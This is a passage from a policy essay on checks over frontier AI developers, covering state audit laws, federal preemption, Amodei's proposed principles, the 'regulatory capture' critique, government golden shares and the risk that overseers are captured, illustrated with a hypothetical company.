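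The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as it stood before final passage, barred auditors from having a financial interest in the developer or being paid based on the audit's result. Auditors would see unredacted documents and assess whether the senior staff in charge of safety had real authority. That assessment comes closest to addressing the problem of a weak board. But the auditors would mainly check whether the company had kept its promises, so a developer could pass by promising little. The audit provisions also did not require auditors to report to the directors.

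Congress may override these laws. A House proposal from June would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September would also displace state AI laws, but would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

### Amodei's plan and the charge of "regulatory capture"

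In November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law built on five principles. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, internal use or training.
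- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model would have to wait before it could help to improve future ones.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

These powers would cover a project like Lund's, which a rule about releases would miss. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. A board that meets every three months would nearly always meet during a 90-day wait, so it could examine a model before that model began building its successor. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily, but a quarterly meeting would fall within that period only about 15 percent of the time.

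David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. He argued that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but makers of small custom models cannot. If compliance cost $100 million a year, it would take 0.5 percent of Tarn's $20 billion income but 20 percent of the income of a rival that earns $500 million.

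Sacks has a point about companies trying to catch up with the leaders. He is less convincing about small custom models, because Amodei's principles concern frontier models and a law could exempt smaller developers, as the state laws largely do. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about such exemptions, since people can download and alter small models until few safeguards remain.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raised a different objection to Amodei's September plan. Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow, so Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, because one company that defects can endanger the public. That risk is a good reason to pass a law, but it isn't a reason to let Anthropic write it.

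The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, and Congress had passed no new law by early December. Democrats will control both houses from January and say AI will be a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

### A government share with a veto

A government can also get a veto by holding a golden share. The share usually carries little or no claim on profits, but the company needs the holder's consent for specified actions. Britain kept such shares in several companies it privatized in the 1980s, mainly to prevent foreign takeovers.

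The American government received a golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025, when it allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company. U.S. Steel needs the government's consent to move its headquarters, shift production abroad or close certain plants. That September, it planned to stop processing steel at its works in Granite City, Illinois. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company that the government would use its veto, and U.S. Steel reversed the decision.

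A golden share in an AI developer could let the government veto training a model above a set capability, moving weights abroad or removing a safety committee. The veto would bind even a founder with most of the votes, and the government would not have to show that a model met a legal definition of danger. The main objection is that this gives the government too much freedom. U.S. Steel's golden share gives the veto to Donald Trump by name while he is president, and then to the Treasury and Commerce departments. He used it to keep a plant running, which has little to do with national security.

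### Can a strong check be misused?

Suppose the government holds a golden share in Tarn and wants a model for domestic surveillance. Lund refuses, so officials threaten to block Tarn's next training run until he agrees. A veto is safer than a power to give orders, but an official can threaten a veto to get much the same result.

Officials might also use the share to block Lund's dismissal if he wins them over by offering them exclusive use of a hacking model. California's law makes exceptions for the federal government. It excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

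Private overseers can be captured too. A developer can flatter or hire its evaluators, and the people who choose the members of a body like Anthropic's trust can change its character over time. Lund has a reason to capture any group strong enough to intervene, and can offer its members a great deal.

Dividing the power to stop a release among several bodies makes capture harder. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a draft bill from Anthropic in which independent evaluators would report a danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge to stop the release. The model would have to threaten at least $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and no other agency could suspend it.

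An official with a grudge would therefore need evidence and a judge's agreement. But each extra step gives a reckless leader more time, and a judge may struggle to assess a model that its own developers do not understand. Federal judges can already issue a temporary order, normally lasting no more than 14 days, without hearing the other side. A similar order could halt a training run while the court examined the evidence. A two-week halt would preserve the choice of whether to proceed and do the company little harm, unless officials kept asking for new orders.
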